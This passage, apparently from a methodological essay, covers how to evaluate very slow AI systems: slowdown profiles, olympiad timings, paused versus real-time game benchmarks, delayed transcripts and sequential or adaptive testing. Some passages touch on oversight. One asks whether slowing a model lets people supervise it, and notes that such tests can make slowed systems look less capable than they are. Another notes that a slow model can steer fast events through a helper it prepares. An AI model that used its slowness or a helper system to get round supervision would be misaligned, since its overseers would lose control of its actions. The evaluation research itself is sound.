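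Other errors make the slope too small. If the evaluator drops tasks that the system didn't finish, the data will lack the slowest runs, which are likely to be on long tasks. The evaluator should instead record the time for each unfinished task as "at least this long" and use survival analysis, as medical researchers do for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Errors in the human times also tend to flatten the line, so the evaluator should time more than one person on each task.

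Even a correct slope can have several explanations. A system that rereads everything it has written before each new step would take about four times as long for twice as many steps, so its slope would approach 2 even though it doesn't search. An engineer might fix this without changing how the system reasons. A slope below 1 can come from slow output, as with Hawking, whose slow communication mattered much less for a whole paper than for a conversation.

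### The lookup-table machine

A machine could have a very good slowdown profile without reasoning at all. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such a machine as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a typed conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine. Their machine uses a table that lists every possible conversation of a certain length, with a suitable reply at each point. The philosopher Ned Block reinvented the idea in 1981 and argued that such a machine would not be intelligent, even though it would pass the test.

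Timing wouldn't expose this machine. It looks up every reply, so it takes no longer to answer a question that a person would need an hour to think through than to answer a remark about the weather, and its slope would be close to 0. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce computation to a minimum.

The problem with the machine is its size. Suppose a ten-minute typed conversation has 2,000 characters, and that on average there are two sensible choices for each. The table then needs 2^2000 entries, or about 10^602, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Every further character doubles the table. Exhaustive search has the opposite problem, because it needs little memory but its time explodes. An evaluator who logs both memory and time can catch both. (Partial lookup tables are more realistic. A system that met the test questions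 during its training might answer the hard ones as quickly as the easy ones, so the timed tasks should be new.)

Some philosophers and computer scientists think this growth matters for whether something is intelligent. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) traces the argument to replies to John Searle's Chinese room. Critics objected that Searle's story makes people imagine a very simple program, like the giant table. They agreed that a table would understand nothing, but no such table could exist. To explain how a small, fast program could pass the same test, one would have to assume that it has abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

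Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but declines to say whether efficiency can make the difference between having a mind and not having one. He makes the more modest claim that a finite table could pass a Turing test of limited length, so anyone who thinks computers can never pass has to argue about the time and memory they would need, not just what they can compute in principle.

Aaronson's paper supports looking at growth, but it also suggests that a slope of 2 shouldn't cause much alarm. He regards small gaps, such as the one between *n* steps and 2*n*, as too dependent on technology to have much philosophical interest. He cares instead about the gap between polynomial growth (*n*, *n*² or *n*³ steps for a problem of size *n*) and exponential growth (such as 2^*n*, which doubles each time *n* rises by one). If a person's time on a kind of problem grows polynomially, so does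 the time of a system with *b* = 2. Exponential growth would show up as a line that keeps getting steeper as the tasks get longer. Finding such a bend takes at least three task lengths, and a very slow system may not finish tasks of the third length.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

AI systems have given excellent answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems but took far longer than contestants are allowed. Contestants, who are under 20, get two sessions of 4.5 hours with three problems in each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two systems together solved four of that year's six problems, one within minutes and the others in up to three days. The systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

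AlphaProof, which solved three of the four, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network suggests the next steps of a proof and a search program tries them out. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that for very hard problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem and trains on them before it finds a proof. This took two to three days for each of the three problems. This extra training counts towards *s*, unlike the weeks of training before the contest, because AlphaProof has to repeat it for each new problem of this difficulty.

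The second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither timing includes the time experts spent translating the problems by hand.

A contestant has 90 minutes per problem on average, so AlphaProof's slowdown factor was about 30 to 50. The factor was 11 to 16 compared with a contestant who spent a whole session on one problem. Under the contest's time limit, the two systems would have scored 7 points instead of 28, because only the geometry proof would have been ready.

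Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped mark the solutions, called one of the constructions very impressive and well beyond what he had thought was possible. He also said that the program had needed over 60 hours for some problems, and that contestants with that much time would undoubtedly have scored higher. Hubert and colleagues accept that AlphaProof took far longer than the contestants were allowed, but reply that earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest olympiad problems. The extra time weakens the comparison with silver medallists, but the proofs are no less an achievement for a machine.

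The results are too limited for a slowdown profile because there are only three proofs and nobody timed the contestants on each problem. If a good contestant took half an hour on Problem 1 and four hours on Problem 6, the hardest, then 60 hours of computing on each would give slowdown factors of 120 and 15, and AlphaProof would look relatively faster on harder problems. But AlphaProof never solved the two combinatorics problems, so they have no finishing time. Skills were also very uneven across subjects. If a person needs an hour for the geometry problem, AlphaGeometry 2 was about 190 times faster.

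Some evidence suggests that AlphaProof did more than search blindly, and that training had taught it where to look. After its main training, it could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulated lines of search, while earlier versions could not reach that level with far more.

### Later systems within contest time

AI systems met the time limit a year later. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour sessions. An experimental OpenAI model also reached gold level. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used.

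In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result only seven of 666 contestants achieved. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems after the contestants had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. The investor Deedy Das said four other models also scored the full 42 points in his own test. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) pointed out that AI agents marked that test instead of the olympiad's graders.

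*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detailed timings for a lower-scoring 2026 system. The system, based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. It worked on all three problems of a session at the same time, starting with 384 attempted proofs of each. The four solutions that earned full marks were ready within 76 minutes. The other two, worth one point each, were ready within 100 minutes, and the system found nothing better before the deadline.

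The team then let the program continue. After 8 hours and 25 minutes it produced a new solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. Its solution to Problem 3 did not improve. Both problems had scored one point at the deadline, so only the longer run showed that more time would help with Problem 6.

The system's speed depended on a large amount of hardware. It had used about 1,464 processor-hours by the time it had all six solutions. If the work divided evenly, eight of the same processors would have taken 183 hours, about 20 times the contestants' nine hours. The system would then have been about as slow as AlphaProof, with no change to its method or answers.

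The later results don't show that AlphaProof itself was only slow. Gemini Deep Think and the Nemotron system don't use Lean, so their speed is weak evidence of what AlphaProof would have done on a faster computer.

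## Running tests so that slowness does not decide the result

AlphaProof could take days over a proof because an olympiad problem doesn't change while the system works on it. Many other tasks do change during that time, so an evaluator who gives them to a very slow system will learn only that it is slow.

How to keep slowness from deciding the result depends on whether the task changes while the system thinks. Written problems don't change. In turn-based settings, such as chess or a negotiation by letter, the situation changes only when somebody makes a move. Video games and other simulations usually run on their own, but an evaluator can pause them. Live conversations, markets and physical work continue whether or not the system has responded. A paused environment is a test setting that stays still until the system acts, while a real-time environment keeps changing as the system thinks.

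### Written problems and turn-based settings

For written problems, the evaluator can drop the time limit, but test software often has other limits, such as a one-hour cap on each run or a login that expires. At *s* = 1,000, a one-hour limit would cut off every task that takes a person more than 3.6 seconds. The evaluator should remove such limits beforehand and record any run that still hits one as unfinished rather than wrong. The time log can still show whether the system would have met a deadline.

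Turn-based settings also allow waiting, but the opponent gets extra time too. A chess game of 40 moves at two minutes each takes a person 80 minutes of thinking. At *s* = 100, the same thinking takes the system five and a half days, and a human opponent could analyse the position every night. The evaluator should therefore show the opponent the board for only two minutes per move, or use a chess program with a fixed amount of computation as the opponent. At *s* = 1,000, the game would take 56 days, so the evaluator would have to start from a position near the end and would not see the system play a whole game.

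Slowness puts a player at almost no disadvantage in the Pokémon games for Nintendo's Game Boy, since battles are turn-based and the character mostly stands still until someone presses a button. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* after roughly 800 hours, using tools that an independent engineer had built for it. A second run, with revised tools, took about half as long. People usually need 25 to 30 hours, so the slowdown factor was about 30 in the first run and 15 in the second. An evaluator who stopped the first run after three weeks (504 hours) would have recorded a failure, even though the model was able to finish the game.

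How long such a run takes depends on how much time the model spends deciding on each button press and how many presses it needs. A model that keeps walking in circles needs more presses. Faster hardware would shorten each decision but wouldn't reduce the number of presses, so the evaluator should log both numbers.

### Pausing, slowing and counting tokens

Most existing benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support and coding pause while the model decides, according to *System1-Arena* (2026). *V-MAGE* (2025), a collection of video games for models that can read images, pauses explicitly so that models running on slower servers are not at a disadvantage. A model in V-MAGE makes one decision roughly every 100 milliseconds of game time, however long it thinks.

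Pausing can give the system an unfair advantage, though. No human player can think for an hour between two frames of a video game, so a paused score isn't comparable with the score of a person who played live. The evaluator could let people play the paused version too, or slow the game down by the system's slowdown factor, as in Dennett's universe, where a mind that slows down with its surroundings loses nothing. At *s* = 1,000, a five-minute game would then take three and a half days. Slowing the game also requires a good estimate of *s* for the kind of decisions the game involves.

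A third option is to advance the game according to how much work the system has done. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) advance the game one step each time the model produces a fixed number of tokens. A system then gets the same score on slow hardware as on fast hardware, but thinking too long can still lower its score. Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons between different models may be unfair, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. A brain simulation produces no tokens, but an evaluator could advance the game by one second for each second of simulated brain activity.

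### The StarCraft II experiment

In 2024 Lester Leong tested how slowing down a language model affects its play in a real-time game. He hoped that people, or weaker AI systems, might be able to supervise a powerful AI if it ran slowly enough. He used an existing text version of StarCraft II, a game in which players gather minerals, put up buildings and fight with the soldiers they train. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads a summary of its resources, buildings and enemies, and replies with an assessment and a list of actions.

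The developers of the text version had reported that this model won 11 of 20 games against the built-in opponent at Level 5, with the game paused during each response. When Leong let the game keep running during responses, the win rate fell from about 50% to 0%. He therefore switched to Level 1, the easiest opponent, and added delay on top of the model's average response time of 6.153 seconds.

| Added delay | Average response time | Games won |
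|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 of 10 |

The model was the same in every row, and a fall from ten wins to none is far too large to be chance, so the delay must have caused the losses. Ten games per row are too few to show exactly where the win rate drops. Seven wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate of 35% to 93%, and two wins with 3% to 56% (95% confidence intervals). The apparently sharp drop between 300% and 400% could therefore be gradual. Leong would have needed about a hundred games per row to estimate each win rate to within ten percentage points.

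The numbers also depend on how the model gave its orders. Each response in Leong's published examples contained ten actions, which went into a queue, and the game carried them out in order even if no new response had arrived. This let the model keep building while it worked on its next response. With one action per response, it would probably have started losing at shorter delays. But the queued actions were based only on what had happened before the model wrote them, so an attack could destroy a base before the model read about it.

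Leong's log gives reason to doubt his view that the quality of the model's decisions stayed high throughout. Almost 14 minutes into one losing game, the model had 12,120 unspent minerals, a single building for training soldiers and an army of 32 workers, and it described this as the early stage of the game. Delay could explain the unspent minerals, since they pile up when orders come late, but it could hardly explain why the model misjudged the stage of the game. A reader also noticed that the text version wrongly refused to construct one type of building. The error occurred at every delay, so it probably had little effect on the trend.

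### Practice at the slower pace

One commenter raised the more serious objection that the model had never learned to play slowly. A fast player can steer individual soldiers through a fight, while a slow one should build defences that fire automatically and concentrate on the economy. A model that hasn't learned this plays worse than it could at that speed. The commenter warned that such tests would systematically make slowed systems look less capable, and so safer, than they are. The suggested remedy was to train a system from scratch on a much simpler game, such as Pong, at many speeds at once.

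Leong replied that this might be true of systems whose skill comes mainly from training, but perhaps not of the reasoning models then appearing. A good enough reasoner could notice that it was too slow and work out a more suitable strategy without practice.

Later evidence supports the commenter. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play Snake and Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road. Some copies practised with the game paused, and others with a game that kept moving, slowly at first and then faster. The table shows how often each group won a version of Frogger that neither group had practised, in which the frog also has to return.

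| Tokens per game step | Trained with the game paused | Trained in real time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 69.3% |

The copy that had practised with pauses made no logical mistakes in these games. Every time it lost, a car hit the frog while the model was still thinking. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because the other copies also received new information about the traffic while reasoning. But in Snake, where Schneider and colleagues added the changes one at a time, real-time practice alone raised the average reward at the fastest setting from 0.02 to 0.55 out of 1, and all the changes together raised it to 0.85.

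Leong's reply has some support too. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 100 short visual games. Astra passed 9% of them in real time, and 31% when it could also write and run code. In one game, the player has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Astra wrote a script to do the fast part, which found and clicked the keys within 200 milliseconds. The weaker GPT-6 Luna improved only from 1% to 5%.

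A system that reasons about a time limit can still miss it. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a board game in which Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds for its move, kept rechecking the coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds. An evaluator should therefore treat a poor real-time score as a lower bound on what the system could do at its current speed, unless the system has practised at that pace or has had a chance to write itself a faster helper.

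### Paused and real-time scores since 2025

Wen and colleagues' Real-Time Reasoning Gym contains a road-crossing game, Snake and *Overcooked*, in which two players cook together. If the model has no action ready when a step ends, the game uses a default, such as carrying on in the same direction. An agent that used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to plan several moves ahead scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. An agent that always answered within the step was unaffected by the pace, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues then ran both agents at once and let the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. The combination's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure.

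In a repeat of the test timed by the clock, each game advanced one step every six minutes. The planning agent scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00 in the three games. If a person takes about a second to choose a move, this pace is already 360 times slower than normal play, and the agent was still too slow. This is one of the few measured cases in which a system that plays well with enough time fails even when the game is slowed hundreds of times.

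Most tests since then have compared a real-time version with a paused one.

| Test | System | Real time | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong, StarCraft II at Level 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | about 50% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, hardest level | GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 75% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, all levels | GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 30% |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 70% |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 70% |
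| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 58% |

Aggarwal and Welleck also slowed their games by different factors. Astra's pass rate rose from 9% at normal speed to 17% at a quarter of the speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. Its pass rate in the paused games was 18 points higher than at the slowest speed, so some games stayed hard unless they were paused. One of the researchers passed 9 of 20 games (45%) on first sight. Astra beat that score in the paused games, but the researcher had played live.

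They also built a version of every game that needs no quick reactions. Luna and a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, each passed 1% of the original games at the hardest level. Without time pressure, Luna passed 17% and Qwen 2%, so their equal scores on the original games hid quite different abilities. Pausing can't help a model that doesn't know what to do. Zhang and Griffiths (2025) found this in *VideoGameBench*, which uses ten commercial games from the 1990s. The best models completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and only 1.6% of the version that pauses.

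Tang and colleagues compared three clocks on 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% when the task paused, 14% by the real clock, and 30% when 64 tokens counted as one second. The token clock removes differences in server speed, so the remaining gap to the paused score comes largely from how much the model thinks before it acts. (The model also saw only one picture per second, which made fast games harder under every clock.)

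Time pressure can also disadvantage people. In the same tests, 27 human participants succeeded in 72% of their attempts at the games, compared with 32% for the best AI system. On the web tasks, people succeeded in only 7% of attempts, compared with 52% for Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to read the unfamiliar rules. An evaluator who saw only the web result might wrongly conclude that people are unable to do tasks such as booking a cinema seat.

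Letting a game keep running while a model responds can reverse a ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when they were paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.5.

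Pan and colleagues then let the slow model study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused copies and write instructions for Jev. With these instructions, Jev's average rose to 24.2 without any help from the slow model during play. A slow system can therefore influence events that move much too fast for it if it can prepare a fast system in advance. Evaluators worried about real-time dangers should test the slow system together with a fast helper.

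### Settings that cannot be paused

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, worked out what a slow agent has to lose in a world that doesn't stop. They measure the reward it misses compared with an ideal agent, and split this loss into three parts:

total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay

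The loss from inaction arises because the agent does nothing useful between its decisions, and running extra copies of the agent can remove this loss. If a decision takes 1,000 seconds and the world changes every second, 1,000 copies that start one second apart will together produce an action every second.

Each action is still based on what the world looked like 1,000 seconds earlier, so the loss from delay remains. In the worst case it grows at least in proportion to

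1 − *p*^*n*

where *n* is the number of steps that pass during one decision, and *p* is the probability of the likeliest next state at the least predictable point. In a perfectly predictable world *p* is 1 and the loss disappears. If *p* is 0.999, the expression is 1% for a delay of 10 steps and 63% for 1,000. Copies can thus help a very slow system water a greenhouse on schedule, but not drive through traffic.

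For most settings of this kind, the evaluator needs a substitute. A live market can't be paused, for example, so the evaluator can replay recorded prices instead, pausing them as needed. The replay leaves out the market's reaction to the system's own trades. The prices should also date from after the system's training, or the system may remember them. *System1-Arena* mentions earlier work in which fitting a model's size to the time available improved its results in a trading simulation. A test of live trading may therefore favour a smaller and less able model.

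Evaluators can test physical work in a simulator, where they control time, though simulators leave out much of the friction and mess of real objects. They can also use real jobs with natural stopping points. At *s* = 1,000, a decision that takes a person ten seconds takes the system almost three hours, so building a shelf would work but pouring concrete would not, because the concrete would start to harden while the system was deciding. A third option is to have the system write instructions for a person to carry out, which tests its planning but not its control of a body.

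Live speech is harder still. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes voice assistants that start reasoning while the user is still talking. On a set of mathematics problems, the reasoning fitted into the remaining speech 88% of the time for a small, fast model and 52% for a slower one. At *s* = 1,000, almost none would fit. In the same paper, a quick process starts speaking while a slower one thinks, which cuts the wait for the first words by about 67%. An evaluator should therefore time the answer itself rather than the first words, and check which process produced it. For a very slow system, the only practical option is to replace speech with text and hide the wait.

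### Delayed transcripts for human judges

Some tests need a human judge, for example to decide which of two conversation partners is the person, or whose advice is better. If one partner replies in half a minute and the other after eight hours, the judge knows which is the machine. Even a judge who doesn't suspect that either is a machine might rate the slower partner lower, since people tend to attribute less of a mind to things that move unusually fast or slowly.

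A delayed transcript hides how long each partner took to answer. The evaluator sends both partners the same question, waits for both answers, and then shows them to the judge at the same pace. In the simplest version, the questions are fixed in advance and the judge reads both finished conversations in one sitting. The judge then can't follow up on evasive answers, and those follow-ups are often the most revealing part of an interview.

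The evaluator can keep follow-up questions by holding back each reply until both the person and the system have answered. If a person needs 30 seconds per answer, the system needs 8.3 hours at *s* = 1,000. A conversation of ten questions then takes three and a half days, and six such conversations fit into a three-week window if the judge replies immediately. A judge who works office hours might manage two questions a day. The evaluator could use judges in different time zones, or have one group ask the questions and another read the finished transcripts and give the verdicts.

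The human partner should see each question only when it is time to answer and have about half a minute to reply, without looking anything up, so that they don't benefit from the wait. The evaluator should exclude questions about the news or the weather, because the answers could show that one partner replied on a different day. The evaluator should also show each reply as a finished block of text, since pauses and corrections while typing would reveal which partner is the machine.

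Judges who read delayed transcripts can't assess interruptions, quick jokes or how well the system keeps up with a group. At a slowdown of *s* = 1,000,000, delayed transcripts don't help, because an answer that takes a human 30 seconds takes the system almost a year.

### Signs that the clock caused the failure

Badly timed actions can have causes other than slowness. Tang and colleagues had an AI model sort 2,326 failed runs by cause, and it attributed 41% to poor handling of time. These included cases where a model overlooked a change on the screen or waited when it should have acted, and fast models made such mistakes too. The following signs point more specifically to slowness, and several together are better evidence than any one alone.

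- The system succeeds when the evaluator pauses the same task, or does better the more the evaluator slows it down. If it also fails the paused version, as Qwen3.8-27B mostly did on the games without time pressure, it probably lacks the ability.
- The action was right for the situation the system had seen. Pan and colleagues describe a game of Snake in which a left turn was safe when the model looked. The response took 824 milliseconds, the game moved every 667, and the turn killed the snake. An evaluator can check this by returning the game to the earlier moment and making the move there.
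- The system failed without doing anything, like the frog in the road. A wrong move can also be the clock's fault, however, if the system had to answer early. Schneider and colleagues forced one model to act within every step. It was never caught thinking, but bad moves ended 76% of its games at the fastest setting and only 3% at the slowest.
- More thinking helps in the paused test and hurts in real time. With higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58% in the paused tasks of Tang and colleagues and fell from 16% to 8% by the real clock.
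- The log contains expired logins, default moves or answers that break off in the middle.
- People fail as well when the evaluator speeds the task up by the system's slowdown factor. If nobody can play Snake at a hundred times its normal speed, a system at *s* = 100 that loses at normal speed has not shown that it plays worse than a person.

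## Reaching a verdict from few answers

Even when a test doesn't penalise slowness, a very slow system gives the evaluator few answers to judge. At *s* = 1,000, it needs almost 42 days for a task that takes a person an hour, so it finishes fewer than nine such tasks in a year. The evaluator has to choose tasks that reveal the most and stop as soon as the results are clear. All testing times for such a system are calculated, not measured.

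### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to inspect manufactured goods without checking more of them than necessary, and he published the mathematics in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). An inspector usually decides in advance how many items to check. Under Wald's method, the inspector keeps checking until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two courses of action. Before starting, the inspector decides what risk of each kind of mistake is acceptable, as Wald explained in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945).

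Suppose a capable system would succeed at 80% of a kind of task, and an incapable one at 20%. A success is four times as likely from the capable system (0.8 / 0.2), so each success multiplies the odds that the system being tested is capable by four. By the same reasoning, each failure divides those odds by four. Only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters, and a difference of three makes the results 4³ = 64 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

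If the evaluator stops when successes and failures differ by three, a system with a true success rate of 80% gets the wrong verdict with probability 1/65, or about 1.5%. The final lead of successes over failures is +3 in 64 of 65 cases and −3 in the other, which averages 2.91. Each task adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the lead on average, so the test takes an average of 2.91 / 0.6 = 4.8 tasks. A fixed-length test decided by majority needs 11 tasks to be as reliable.

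| Success rates to tell apart | Lead needed | Chance of error | Average number of tasks | Average time for one-hour tasks at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 202 days |
| 30% and 70% | 4 | 3.3% | 9.4 | 13 months |
| 40% and 60% | 8 | 3.8% | 37 | 4.2 years |

At *s* = 100 the first test takes 20 days on average, which just fits into a three-week evaluation. At *s* = 1,000 the evaluator would have to use much shorter tasks. Seven four-minute tasks fit into three weeks, and a test with a lead of three ends by the seventh task in 89% of cases. The result would show whether the system can do four-minute tasks, but it may be weak evidence about longer ones.

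Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, when one of the two hypotheses is true, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer tasks on average. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the method to check whether an update has lowered an ordinary AI agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. By its calculation, a test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109, while Wald's needs about 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. But even 34 one-hour tasks would take almost four years at *s* = 1,000, so an evaluator of a very slow system can't realistically detect such small differences.

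The 202-day estimate also depends on failures taking no longer than successes. In practice, the evaluator has to decide when to give up on an unfinished task. If the time limit is three times the expected duration and every failure uses all of it, the test takes about 283 days for the capable system and 525 for the incapable one. A negative verdict would then take almost twice as long as a positive one.

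The two mistakes needn't be equally likely. An evaluator who mainly fears overlooking a dangerous system could accept "capable" at a lead of two and "incapable" only at a deficit of four. This lowers the chance of missing a capable system to 0.4%, and recognising one takes 3.3 tasks on average, but an incapable system is judged capable 6% of the time.

If the true success rate is 50%, Wald's method with a required lead of three takes nine tasks on average (more than a year at *s* = 1,000), and either verdict is equally likely. The calculation assumes that every task has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. Evaluators can come close to meeting these assumptions by drawing tasks at random from a pool and starting each one from the same saved copy of the running system, so that it can't learn from earlier tasks. If the window closes before the lead is large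 enough, the right verdict is "undecided", because the test hasn't established that the system is incapable.

### Choosing tasks that are hard to pass by luck

A better choice of tasks can save more time than a better stopping rule. An incapable system that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options is right 25% of the time. If a capable system is right 80% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is capable by only 3.2. If the task is instead to write a complete proof, a capable system might succeed 80% of the time and an incapable one 1% of the time. One correct proof then multiplies the odds by 80, while three correct multiple-choice answers multiply them by about 33.

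If the evaluator again stops at odds of 64 to 1, a capable system needs about 1.5 such tasks on average, which takes 62 days if each task is one hour of human work. Failures are weaker evidence, because a capable system also fails 20% of the time. Each failure divides the odds by about five, so the evaluator needs three in a row, which takes 125 days, to conclude that the system is incapable.

The 1% figure is the weak point, because the evaluator has to estimate it from weaker systems' results on similar tasks, and it no longer holds if the system saw the proof in training. These tasks may also take longer than multiple-choice questions, which offsets some of the advantage of needing fewer answers. And if competent people often fail the task, a failure is even weaker evidence that the system is not human-level.

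### Adaptive choice of test items

Wald's method determines when to stop testing, but not which task to give next. In computerised adaptive tests, which are used with people, each question depends on the earlier answers. A correct answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so nobody spends much time on questions that are far too easy or too hard.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this approach with language models. They describe each question by its difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model with ability θ answers correctly with probability

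*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

and the question provides this much information about its ability:

*I* = *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The information is greatest when *p* is 50%, which happens when the difficulty equals the ability. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the question with the largest *I*. Hofmann and colleagues took the values of *a* and *b* from the results of 102 earlier models. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, their method used fifty times fewer questions than random selection and gave less noisy and more valid results. They measured validity by predicting how models rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for a rival method.

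The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Five questions with *a* = 2 and difficulty exactly matched to the system's ability would give a standard error of 0.45, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. Halving this error takes four times as many questions. An evaluator could therefore roughly estimate a slow system's ability from a handful of good questions, but could not distinguish it from systems of similar ability.

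Existing adaptive tests use more questions than that. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) stops a test when the standard error is small enough, but only after at least 30 questions, because estimates from fewer can be unstable. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this method needed 41 questions instead of 5,600. If a person takes 20 seconds per question, a system at *s* = 1,000 would need nine and a half days for the short test and three and a half years for the full one. If each question took a person an hour, even the short test would take the system 4.7 years.

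In both methods, the rule for choosing questions ignores how long an answer takes. For a very slow system, the evaluator should instead choose the questions that provide the most information per hour. A question that the system has an 80% chance of answering correctly provides 64% as much information as an equally discriminating one with a 50% chance. If the easier question takes a quarter of the time to answer, it provides more than twice as much information per hour. The evaluator would then prefer somewhat easier questions, as long as they still tested the ability in dispute.

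In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that adaptive tests take more wall-clock time because each question has to wait for the previous answer. This matters for a fast model that can answer hundreds of questions at once. A single slow system has to answer questions one at a time anyway, so choosing each question after the previous answer adds almost no time.

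Their warning about calibration is more serious. Difficulty ratings come from earlier models, and when a new model differs greatly from them, questions drawn at random may work just as well as questions chosen using the ratings. A slow system could be unlike anything evaluators have tested. A simulated brain might find arithmetic hard and facial expressions easy, while the ratings came from language models with the opposite strengths. Long tasks also have fewer earlier results to go by. The ten agent benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) have published results for only 12 to 101 agents each, while Li and colleagues could draw on more than 3,000 models. The smallest of these benchmarks has 45 tasks, which would take more than five years at *s* = 1,000 if each took a person an hour.

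### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an adaptive test that grades environments by program length and running time, so it needs no earlier test-takers. Their test also adapts the time allowed, because the examiner may have no idea how fast the system is. It works as follows:

1. The time slot starts at one microsecond and the difficulty at 1.
2. The program picks an unused environment of about the current difficulty, and the system acts in it until the slot ends. Its average reward *R* lies between −1 and 1.
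3. The difficulty changes by the factor 1 + *R*/2. A perfect round raises it by half, the worst possible round halves it, and a reward of zero leaves it unchanged.
4. The next slot is one and a half times as long.
5. The examiner can stop the test after any round, and the score is the average reward over all rounds.

A system that acts at random has an expected reward of zero in these environments, so it gains nothing by acting quickly. Making the difficulty follow the size of the reward also prevents a system from failing slightly in one round to get back to easy environments, where it could then earn high rewards.

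The microsecond start costs little time. By the end of a slot of length *t*, the test has taken

*t* + (2/3)*t* + (2/3)²*t* + … ≈ 3*t*

Suppose the evaluator wants a slot long enough for the system to perform 100 actions, and a person needs one second for each. A person reaches such a slot after about 5 minutes, a system at *s* = 1,000 after about 3.5 days, and a system at *s* = 1,000,000 after nine and a half years.

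The early rounds do, however, lower the score. A person who needs a second per action can do nothing in the first 35 rounds and scores zero in each. The system at *s* = 1,000 does nothing for 52 rounds. If we assume that both earn an average reward of 0.8 in every later round, they score as follows:

| Moment when the test stops | Person | System at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 rounds with actions | 0.20 (6 minutes) | 0.15 (4.3 days) |
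| After 68 rounds in total (22 days) | 0.39 | 0.19 |

In the first row, the system gets a thousand times as long as the person and acts equally well, but still scores a quarter less. More testing would remove this penalty in theory, because the empty rounds would make up a shrinking share of the total, but each round takes 50% longer than the last. To raise its score to 0.4, the system would need as many rounds with actions as without, and the test would last about 130,000 years. A person would reach that score in 49 days. The empty rounds also use up environments, so the easiest ones may be gone by the time the system can act.

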